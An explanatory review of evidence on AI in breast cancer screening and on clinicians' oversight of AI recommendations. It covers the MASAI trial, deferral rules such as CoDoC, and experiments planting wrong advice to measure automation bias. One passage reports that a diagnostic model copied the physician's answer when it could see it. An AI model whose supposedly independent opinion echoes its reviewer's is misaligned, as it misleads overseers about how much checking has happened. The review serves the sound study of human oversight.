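The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could take over most of the second reader's work. Between April 2021 and December 2022 it randomised 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or reading with Transpara, a program made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Sixteen radiologists at one unit in Malmö read all the images. Before each session a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

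ScreenPoint trained and tested Transpara on more than 200,000 examinations, including earlier mammograms showing cancers that radiologists had missed. The program scores each examination from 1 to 10, and about a tenth of examinations should receive each score. The score determines how many radiologists read the images and what help they get.

| Score | Radiologists | Marks on suspicious areas | Instruction on recall |
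|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | Usual judgement |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | Usual judgement |
| 10 | Two | Yes | Usual judgement, but recall the top 1% unless the finding is an obvious false alarm |

Radiologists see the score from the start, both in the worklist and beside the image. They first read the image without the marks, then turn the marks on. They alone decide whether to recall a woman, and difficult cases can still go to a consensus meeting. They can clear a woman with the highest score, or recall one with the lowest because they see a tumour or she has reported a lump. Transpara failed to process the images of 342 women, who had ordinary double reading instead.

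The trial's designers wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They reasoned that readers who know cancer is rare among low scores and common among high scores will raise fewer false alarms in the first group and miss fewer tumours in the second. This uses the same human tendency that causes automation bias. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely on the software too much over time.

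### What the trial found

The main results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues), published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The figures for recalls and workload come from an interim report, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | With software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
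| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial mainly tested whether fewer readings would lead to more interval cancers, which are those that appear between screening rounds. Its designers had set the acceptable limit at a 20% increase. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out a 20% increase but does not establish a reduction.

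The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it may partly reflect the detection of harmless cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers, so detecting a harmless cancer raises it as much as detecting a dangerous one. Radiologists using the software found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 with the software and 93 without it). Most of the other additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening round, and some might never have harmed the woman.

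Some evidence suggests that the extra cancers mattered. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the software group had no more low-grade in situ cancers (early growths that may never spread) than the other group. It also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89. If the software mainly finds dangerous cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer advanced tumours in the next screening round.

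The software group had only seven more false alarms than the control group, and 44.2% fewer readings. Almost all of that reduction comes from the 92% of women whose images went to one radiologist instead of two. The trial did not measure reading time, but at the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, the 48,444 readings avoided would have taken about 970 hours.

Radiologists often overrode the software's strongest warnings. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, Transpara put 490 examinations in its top 1%. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women and found cancer in 136. Recalling all 490 would have added up to 301 false alarms to the 617 already in the software group. Automatically recalling women with the highest scores would therefore have been a poor substitute for a radiologist's judgement, at least in a programme that recalls as few women as Sweden's does.

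### What a trial with a radiologist on every image leaves open

A radiologist read every image in both groups, so MASAI does not test what happens when software alone clears a woman. For most women, it compares one radiologist who has software with two who have none. It also changed the number of readers at the same time as it added a displayed score and marks on the image. A single radiologist with marks on every image might have done equally well without sorting by score.

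The readers were also unusually well prepared to work without a second reader. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and they worked with one program and one make of X-ray machine. The gain in cancers found rose during the trial, from 20% in the first 80,000 women to 29% in the whole group. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the software and perhaps came to trust it more. That trust helps when the score is right, but wrong software ratings have misled radiologists in experiments.

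In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the software served as an independent reader, which Transpara did not do in MASAI. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the software found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists. The software alone found 0.98 times as many, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04. The comparison is precise because radiologists and software assessed the same women, but the study did not run screening without radiologists, so the figure for software alone describes what it would have found.

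### Deferral with a threshold

MASAI uses the score to decide which cases need a second radiologist, while deferral uses a score to decide whether a case needs any radiologist. Under the simplest deferral rule, the software clears cases that score below a threshold without review, and a clinician takes the rest. A higher threshold saves more work but misses more cancers.

Lång and colleagues report score bands for 39,996 women in the software group. These allow a worked example in which no one had read the mammograms in some bands and the programme had handled the rest as it did. The table leaves out consensus meetings.

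| Scores nobody reads | Readings left | Reduction | Cancers no longer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as in MASAI) | 43,177 | – | 0 of 244 |
| 1–7 | 12,713 | 71% | 6 of 244 |
| 1–9 | 6,362 | 85% | 36 of 244 |

Reading the 30,464 examinations with scores from 1 to 7 takes about 610 hours and finds six cancers, or about 100 hours of a radiologist's time per cancer. Reading the 6,351 examinations with scores of 8 or 9 takes 127 hours and finds 30, or about four hours per cancer. A service short of radiologists might accept a threshold of 7, but it would need a very good reason to accept a threshold of 9.

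False alarms count too. Radiologists recalled 440 women with scores from 1 to 9, and 404 of them had no cancer. That is 11 false alarms for each cancer, so on that count alone reading these images does more good than harm if missing a cancer is at least 11 times as bad as a needless recall. Few people would dispute that. (Leaving the images unread would not prevent all 404 false alarms either, because 114 of the 440 women had reported symptoms and would probably need an examination anyway.)

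*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) assessed 17 ways of using a program called Mia on 10,889 women in Aberdeen, all of whom also had the usual double reading. In one simulation, Mia replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first, whether to recall or to clear. At the least sensitive of the maker's four thresholds, this reduced reading by 44% and missed one of the 106 cancers that double reading had found. In another simulation, Mia used a more sensitive threshold and replaced the second reader only when it and the first reader would both clear the woman. This reduced reading by 37% and missed none of the cancers. The same software can behave differently at the same threshold in another place or year.

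Those savings depend on radiologists reading the same way when they know that no colleague will check the images after them, and on the thresholds still being suitable. At the threshold for live use, Mia flagged 14.6% of examinations, against 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. The maker had advised recalibrating it first, but the team lacked the time and approvals. The team did pause all changes to the X-ray machines and their software, because earlier work had shown that such changes could alter Mia's performance. A working clinic cannot postpone updates indefinitely, so someone has to monitor the flag rate and reset the threshold if the rate drifts too far.

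### Rules learned from clinicians' records

A plain threshold ignores how good the clinicians are. Deferring a doubtful case makes sense only if the clinician is more likely than the software to get it right. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which researchers at Google and elsewhere published in *Nature Medicine* in July 2023, learns from past cases when this is true. In an earlier version, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that others had already searched for the best deferral thresholds in breast screening, but wanted a method that worked with few cases and with commercial software that a hospital cannot alter.

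CoDoC needs only three facts about each past case: the software's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease. From these it estimates how often each combination of score and opinion occurs among people with the disease and among people without it. It smooths the estimates so that cases with similar scores inform each other, because a small set of records may contain only a few dozen cancers. It then calculates the advantage of deferring at every possible score z. Where the software would clear the patient, the advantage is

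A(z) = λ · P(z and clinician flags | disease) − (1 − λ) · P(z and clinician flags | no disease)

The first term represents the cancers a clinician would catch that the software would miss, and the second represents the false alarms she would add. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity matters compared with specificity. CoDoC defers to the clinician wherever A(z) is above zero. Where the software would flag the patient, the calculation instead weighs the false alarms a clinician would remove against the cancers she would wrongly clear.

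This applies the earlier comparison of corrected and spoiled recommendations separately at each score. Suppose that 4 of 1,000 women with a certain score have cancer, and that a radiologist would find 3 of them and recall 20 healthy women. If a missed cancer counts as much as 10 false alarms, finding 3 cancers outweighs up to 30 false alarms, so the radiologist should read these images. At a lower score, only 1 woman in 1,000 has cancer. Even if the radiologist always found it, that would outweigh only 10 false alarms, and the radiologist would still cause 20, so the software should keep these cases.

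Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on old records of 25,856 British women. Double reading had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%, counting every cancer within 39 months. The software alone did worse on both, with 64.9% and 93.9%. One setting of CoDoC, which deferred some cases to double reading, reached 68.3% and 96.9% while cutting the readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. Another setting raised sensitivity to 71.0% but lowered specificity to 95.1%. The team counted this specificity as no worse than double reading's because its test allowed a difference of five percentage points, which is generous for a screening service. With 16 cancers per 1,000 women, as in these records, this setting finds about one more cancer than double reading for every 18 extra false alarms.

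The readers in those records had seen every woman's images, most of them normal. Under CoDoC, they would see a smaller set with a higher proportion of cancers and might read it differently. MASAI's designers expected this effect.

### Images that no radiologist reads

A hospital in Córdoba, Spain, has gone further than MASAI with the same version of Transpara. Its study of 31,301 women, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, compared standard double reading with a strategy in which low-risk examinations count as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists with software support read the rest. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about six more false alarms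 for each extra cancer found. Both increases came from ordinary mammograms. Detection and recalls stayed the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast.

Radiologists found more cancers while looking at a third of the examinations because the software also helped with the examinations they did read, and that gain more than made up for any cancers in the ones they did not. An earlier simulation at the hospital had given its radiologists some grounds for expecting this. In that simulation, software could have spared radiologists over 70% of examinations without lowering sensitivity, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site.

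Other groups have set very different thresholds. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of such strategies, found that the share of examinations cleared automatically ranged from 20% to 70%. In some designs, the software also recalls women with the highest scores by itself, and radiologists read only the examinations with intermediate scores. For chest X-rays, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that software could sort an average of 42.3% of cases alone, and 54.8% in a study of more than half a million real cases. Average sensitivity was 97.8%.

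Routine services have been more cautious. According to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, the Capital Region of Denmark has used software since November 2021 to choose between single and double reading. A radiologist therefore still sees each image. England started a far larger trial, EDITH, in November 2026. It is planned to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

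### When the software is confidently wrong

If the software gives a cancer a very low score, deferral by score does not send the case to a radiologist, because the rule cannot distinguish that woman from the thousands of healthy women with the same score. Changing the threshold cannot fix this without also sending most of the healthy women to a radiologist.

In MASAI, radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 women whom the software scored from 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. The true number of cancers in this group is higher, because radiologists also miss some. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies of the same software in which only 45% of interval cancers had scored 10 at the previous screening. Some of the other 55% were probably not yet visible to either people or software.

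On average, the software still increases the number of cancers found, despite these errors. Without the six cancers, the software group in the first 80,000 women would still have had 238 detected, against 203 with double reading. If radiologists did as well with the remaining images as they did in the trial, a programme that left the low-scoring images unread might therefore find more cancers than two radiologists do now. The objection that some unread images contain cancer has to be weighed against the cancers that double reading misses.

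The average is reassuring only if errors stay rare and scattered, but they could cluster in one type of tumour or after a change of scanner. MASAI contains a possible example in invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. It was the only main type of cancer found less often in the software group, with 31 cases against 40 in the control group. The difference could be chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a retrospective study that does not support the idea that lobular cancers get low scores. But if the software did tend to miss these cancers, a radiologist who reads every image would have a chance to notice, whereas a deferral rule provides no such check.

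Dvijotham and colleagues measured the limits of deferral by score more directly, using five commercial programs that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays from Dhaka. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of them but brought no improvement for the two most accurate. The team then favoured the rule by letting it defer in up to ten separate score ranges and testing it on the same cases used to train it, but it still barely improved on these two programs alone. Radiologists may well have been right in some cases that the software got wrong, but the score gave too little indication of which ones.

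Local data can help when the software fails systematically. When the team tested a mammography program on an American population absent from its training data, its accuracy fell. They retrained only the deferral rule, on several thousand local cases, and the combination then outperformed both the software and the local radiologists. In the British data, too, CoDoC deferred to the readers more often for women over 70, for whom the software raised more false alarms than the readers did, although CoDoC's inputs did not include age. But a rule can be trained to correct for such failures only after biopsies and follow-up have established who had cancer, which can take years for a missed tumour.

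Checking a sample of the unread images is quicker, and it would reveal a sudden large failure, but it would probably miss a doubling of the error rate. If radiologists reread 5% of the 30,464 low-score examinations, they would spend about 30 hours and find 0.3 cancers on average. Roughly three in four such samples would contain no cancers, even if the software worked as it did in the trial.

### Software that requests a review

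A system can also refer examinations to people for reasons other than a middling score, most simply because the images are of a kind it is not meant to assess. Mia excluded 1,260 examinations in Aberdeen, 10.4% of those it received, because they fell outside its intended use. Images from another 4,992 women never reached it, because an old coding error ended the connection after 30 minutes of inactivity. The women were not disadvantaged, because two radiologists were reading every examination. A service that had replaced its second readers with software would have had to find people for thousands of extra readings within about seven months.

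Roy (2026), in *AI-Instigated Human Oversight*, proposes a more ambitious system that monitors itself and passes a case to a person when something looks wrong. One layer measures the uncertainty of the prediction, and another checks whether the prediction makes sense in context. A third checks for ethical problems and for signs that the system is optimizing for a poor stand-in for its real goal, and a fourth keeps people in command. Like a deferral threshold, the uncertainty measure can miss cases where the software is wrong but highly confident. The context check might catch some of those cases, such as an image from an unfamiliar scanner, but Roy has so far described only the design and its mathematics and has not tested it on patients.

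In the live part of the Aberdeen study, Mia flagged 1,345 women for another review after radiologists had already cleared them. Radiologists spent a minute or less on nine in ten of these cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, seven of them invasive. That is about 122 extra reviews for each cancer, compared with roughly 2,300 readings for each additional cancer found by an ordinary second reader. Radiologists had already considered four of the 11 cases in arbitration, the British counterpart of the consensus meeting, and decided against a recall.

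## Experiments on clinicians who review wrong recommendations

Second readers, deferral rules and approval steps all depend on a clinician noticing when the software is wrong. Hospital records seldom show how often clinicians notice, because an unnoticed error leaves no trace until the patient gets worse. Researchers therefore deliberately mix incorrect recommendations with correct ones and count how many of each clinicians reject.

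### Wrong ratings and missing marks on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings on breast images. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table applies each group's two rates to those 40 images.

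| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. Only the very experienced group did better, and only slightly. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives this group's average experience as more than 15 years. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right.

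The drop from about 80% to 20% overstates the harm done by the wrong suggestions, because the correct ones presumably raised the first figure. No one in the study read the images without the system, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging noted. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the radiologists used a simulated product, so the numbers do not apply directly to practice. Choosing the wrong category also does not always mean missing a cancer.

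In a study reported in July 2026, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret 60 mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, with a commercial program that marks and scores suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the program had missed. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, median sensitivity for these cancers was 71% without the program and 39% with it, a difference of four or five cancers. Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers fixated on these images slightly less often with the program, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Such a small change suggests that they often looked at the tumour and dismissed it.

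The program's false alarms did no such harm. On the 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, readers' median specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the program. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on one of these images when unaided, but only two did when the program displayed three marks on it, with scores between 10% and 35%. The low scores may have reassured them, in which case the trust that led readers to miss cancers in other women also helped them avoid false alarms.

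False marks can still mislead readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers as they looked for bulges in the arteries on brain scans. When the software marked something harmless, inexperienced readers' ratings of "unremarkable" fell from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30. The very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times out of 30 with or without the software. Experience protected readers in this small study, but Dratsch's very experienced readers got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong.

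In breast screening, the more worrying error is a cancer that the software fails to mark. Most images in MASAI had only one reader, who knew that the software had given them a low score and had no colleague to catch a missed cancer. The trial still found more cancers than double reading, so any cancers missed this way must have been fewer than the extra ones found. Errors made up nearly half of Chen's set by design, a far higher share than a screening programme would meet.

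### A biased model and a persuasive one

The errors in these experiments had no pattern, but real software can fail repeatedly for one kind of patient. Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of such a bias in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). They gave clinicians nine vignettes (short written cases) of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The Hospitalist reports that 226 saw an AI model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

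A standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations did not reverse this loss, although they revealed the biased model's fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80.

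Based on these figures, a tool that works properly for most patients but is biased for the rest would still raise clinicians' average accuracy, as long as the bias affected fewer than about 28% of patients. A hospital that tracked only the average could therefore see an improvement and overlook that, for example, its oldest patients were getting worse diagnoses than before.

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, add another difficulty because they can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this problem with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them.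 About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed group received wrong advice on only half of its cases, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, each wrong recommendation lowered the score for that case by about 28 points.

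### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Reviewers did much better in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put 38 intensive care physicians in a mock ward in London with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician saw six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose each patient's doses of fluid and of a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for the next hour. A screen then showed an AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation, and the physician could revise the prescription. The researchers then asked whether the physician would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

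The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Each physician saw six, two of which were unsafe because the dose was far too high or too low. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). The abstract reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but this includes physicians who let the recommendation stand and asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Such a request would probably have stopped the dose. As a routine safeguard, though, it would take up a lot of senior colleagues' time, because physicians also asked for a senior opinion in 36% of the safe cases.

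Several features of the experiment may explain why these physicians caught many more errors than the radiologists did. They had chosen their own dose before they saw the AI's, they had no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had tested the system on new patients. The errors were also large. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an unsafe dose may have made the physicians look more reliable than they would be with subtler errors.

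After half of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two junior physicians gave in and accepted a dose they had meant to stop.

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which gave usable data for 19 of them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, report that the AI screen drew 37% more fixations when the advice was unsafe. Almost all of this extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but the sample was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. The physicians also did not look back at the chart or the monitor any more than usual to find out what was wrong. They seem to have rejected the dose because it was far from their own. They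 might be much more likely to accept a wrong dose that was close to what they would have prescribed.

### When reviewers reject correct advice

The formula for errors after review includes the errors that reviewers add by overruling correct recommendations. Two of the experiments report the rates at which reviewers overruled correct and wrong recommendations. These rates can be used to calculate how often the software must be wrong for review to reduce the total number of errors.

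| Reviewers | Wrong outputs corrected or stopped | Right outputs changed or stopped | Review reduces errors only if the software is wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 20% | 20% | 51% of the time |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 25% | 19% | 43% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% | 28% |
| Intensive care physicians (Festor and colleagues) | 83% | 29% | 26% |

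The intensive care physicians caught nearly twice as large a share of the errors as the very experienced radiologists, but they also stopped more correct recommendations, so the two groups have almost the same threshold. No hospital should be using software that is wrong a quarter of the time, so none of these groups would reduce the total number of errors from a reasonably good tool.

However, a plain count is a poor measure in intensive care. A physician who stops a safe dose gives her own instead, which may be just as good because nobody knows the ideal dose in sepsis. If 1% of recommendations were unsafe, physicians behaving as they did in the experiment would stop about 35 safe doses for each unsafe one. Many hospitals would accept 35 harmless substitutions to prevent one extreme overdose, if their physicians had time to check every dose.

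Five radiology societies, in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, call the rejection of an algorithm's information "algorithmic aversion", the opposite of automation bias. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) used an experiment with professional radiologists to examine how it arises. Seeing the AI's predictions did not reliably make the radiologists more accurate. They gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated agreement with the AI as stronger confirmation than it was, because they failed to allow for the overlap between its predictions and their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the software alone than to a radiologist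 using the software.

Radiologists can trust software both too much and too little. These errors do not cancel out, because a radiologist may accept a wrong rating on one image and reject a correct one on the next. Advice to "trust the AI less" would reduce the first kind of error but increase the second, so reviewers need a way to tell which ratings are wrong.

### AI alone and AI with a physician

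Language models have made it easier to measure how much is lost when physicians don't use good advice, because researchers can give the same cases to physicians, to physicians with the model and to the model alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), did this with 50 physicians and GPT-4, the model that then ran ChatGPT. Physicians who had the model scored a median of 76%, and those with only the usual reference sources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians with the model took 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

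*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists this trial beside two from 2025. Goh's group tested decisions about treatment and further care, and McDuff and colleagues at Google counted how often a list of ten diagnoses included the right one. Everett, Bunning and colleagues added a fourth comparison with 70 US physicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026).

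| Trial | Physicians | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025, diagnosis | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Everett and colleagues, 2026, diagnosis | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |

In all four trials, physicians with AI scored higher than physicians without it. They also scored lower than the AI alone, though in the 2025 management trial and Everett's trial this difference was too small to mean much. The trials don't show that physicians read the correct answer and rejected it. In the 2024 trial, physicians had to type their own questions into a chatbot, and some may never have got the answer GPT-4 gave when researchers entered the whole case.

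Everett and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that received the full case, made its own assessment, compared it with the physician's and criticised both. Physicians gained between seven and ten points, compared with two in 2024 on the same kind of vignettes with the same scoring. Much of the earlier gap therefore seems to have come from how physicians used the chatbot. Among physicians who answered first and then saw the AI's assessment, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

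Newer models have widened the gap between AI and unaided physicians. The same 2026 list includes an experiment in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 scored 97% for diagnostic reasoning and physicians scored 74%. On 76 real emergency cases, o1 reached the exact or nearly exact diagnosis at triage 67.1% of the time, against 55.3% for the physicians. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO asks questions and orders tests in simulated cases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that in an early comparison on 56 difficult cases, MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians working without colleagues, textbooks or internet access. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a further study, which Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases, against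 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials, and on 80% of more typical emergency cases, against 47%. Neither MAI-DxO study tested what happens when a physician reviews the AI's conclusions.

Medical Economics describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining the two improved results when people alone were better than the AI, but when the AI alone was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's own. The formula for errors after review predicts the same pattern.

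### Explanations, warnings, training and time

Explanations are the remedy designers propose most often, and their record is mixed. Physicians in the intensive care experiment rated the explanations useful, averaging 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a correct list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians, but a biased list removed much of that benefit, and additional reasoning from the model did not restore it.

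The most favourable result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 published cases, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. They left GPT-4's own mistakes in the advice.

| Form of advice | Gain over no AI | Model's own accuracy | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
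|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 2.5 points (not significant) | 65% for the top one | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who got step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice less often than those who got a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. Those who got a diagnosis with hardly any explanation followed wrong advice just as rarely as the group given reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues credit the reasoning with helping radiologists spot flawed advice, but the reasoning itself does not seem to have helped them catch more errors. The list probably made radiologists worse at spotting errors by giving the impression that nothing had been left out.

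Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it had to reason step by step. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, although it remained after a statistical adjustment across all cases. The catch rates are also based on very few errors, because 80% accuracy leaves four wrong diagnoses out of 20.

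The trial also shows that recognising a wrong recommendation is easier than finding the right one. Radiologists in the step-by-step group overrode about 70% of the wrong diagnoses and accepted more than 90% of the right ones. If every override of a wrong diagnosis had led to the correct one, the group would have been about 87% accurate, better than the model. But the model was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so in at least half of those overrides the radiologist must have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. A hospital that counts overrides as corrected errors will therefore overestimate how well its reviewers perform.

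Another remedy is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the software's. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. Automation bias would lead one to expect the opposite, but the trial contained no planted errors and the AI was usually right, so anchoring on its answer usually helped. Answering first may still be better when the model is wrong.

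Having the physician answer first created an unexpected problem, because the software could read her answer before producing its own, which was meant to be independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the software's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first and 3% of the time when the software had. A physician might take such agreement as confirmation when the software had partly copied her answer. A hospital that wants two independent opinions has to keep the physician's answer from the software, and the software's from the physician, until both are complete.

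The evidence for displaying uncertainty is better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Similar errors had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the 2025 trial, so the warnings may have recovered about half of the loss, though the two trials used different physicians and models.

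The ratings came from three other language models, so they gave the physicians more automated opinions as well as a reason to be vigilant. This method is well suited to catching planted errors, because a researcher inserted them and other models were not particularly likely to make the same ones. When a language model makes its own mistake, other models may make it too, and the light could then turn green for a wrong diagnosis.

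The main evidence on training comes from the trial in Pakistan, where wrong recommendations still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm. Dratsch's team suggested teaching users how a system reaches its recommendations and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but tested neither.

None of these experiments varied the time available. The intensive care physicians averaged 5.4 minutes per patient and caught most of the unsafe doses. The physicians in Pakistan had over 12 minutes per case and still lost 14 points. Good review may require more time, but the extra time was not enough for them. That much time would also be hard to provide in breast screening, where Chen's readers spent 25 seconds on a mammogram without marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more.

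### The 2026 dispute over the clinician in the loop

In 2026 several medical and legal authors argued that health systems rely too much on individual reviewers. In *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan that the AI flags as probably cancerous. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the AI was right. They conclude that this arrangement moves responsibility for the software's safety from its developers to doctors who are already short of time.

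Clinicians in these experiments don't risk being sued, and they can override a recommendation with one click or one sentence. If overriding is riskier or takes more effort in a real clinic, reviewers there may catch fewer errors than the experiments suggest, but they may also wrongly override fewer correct recommendations.

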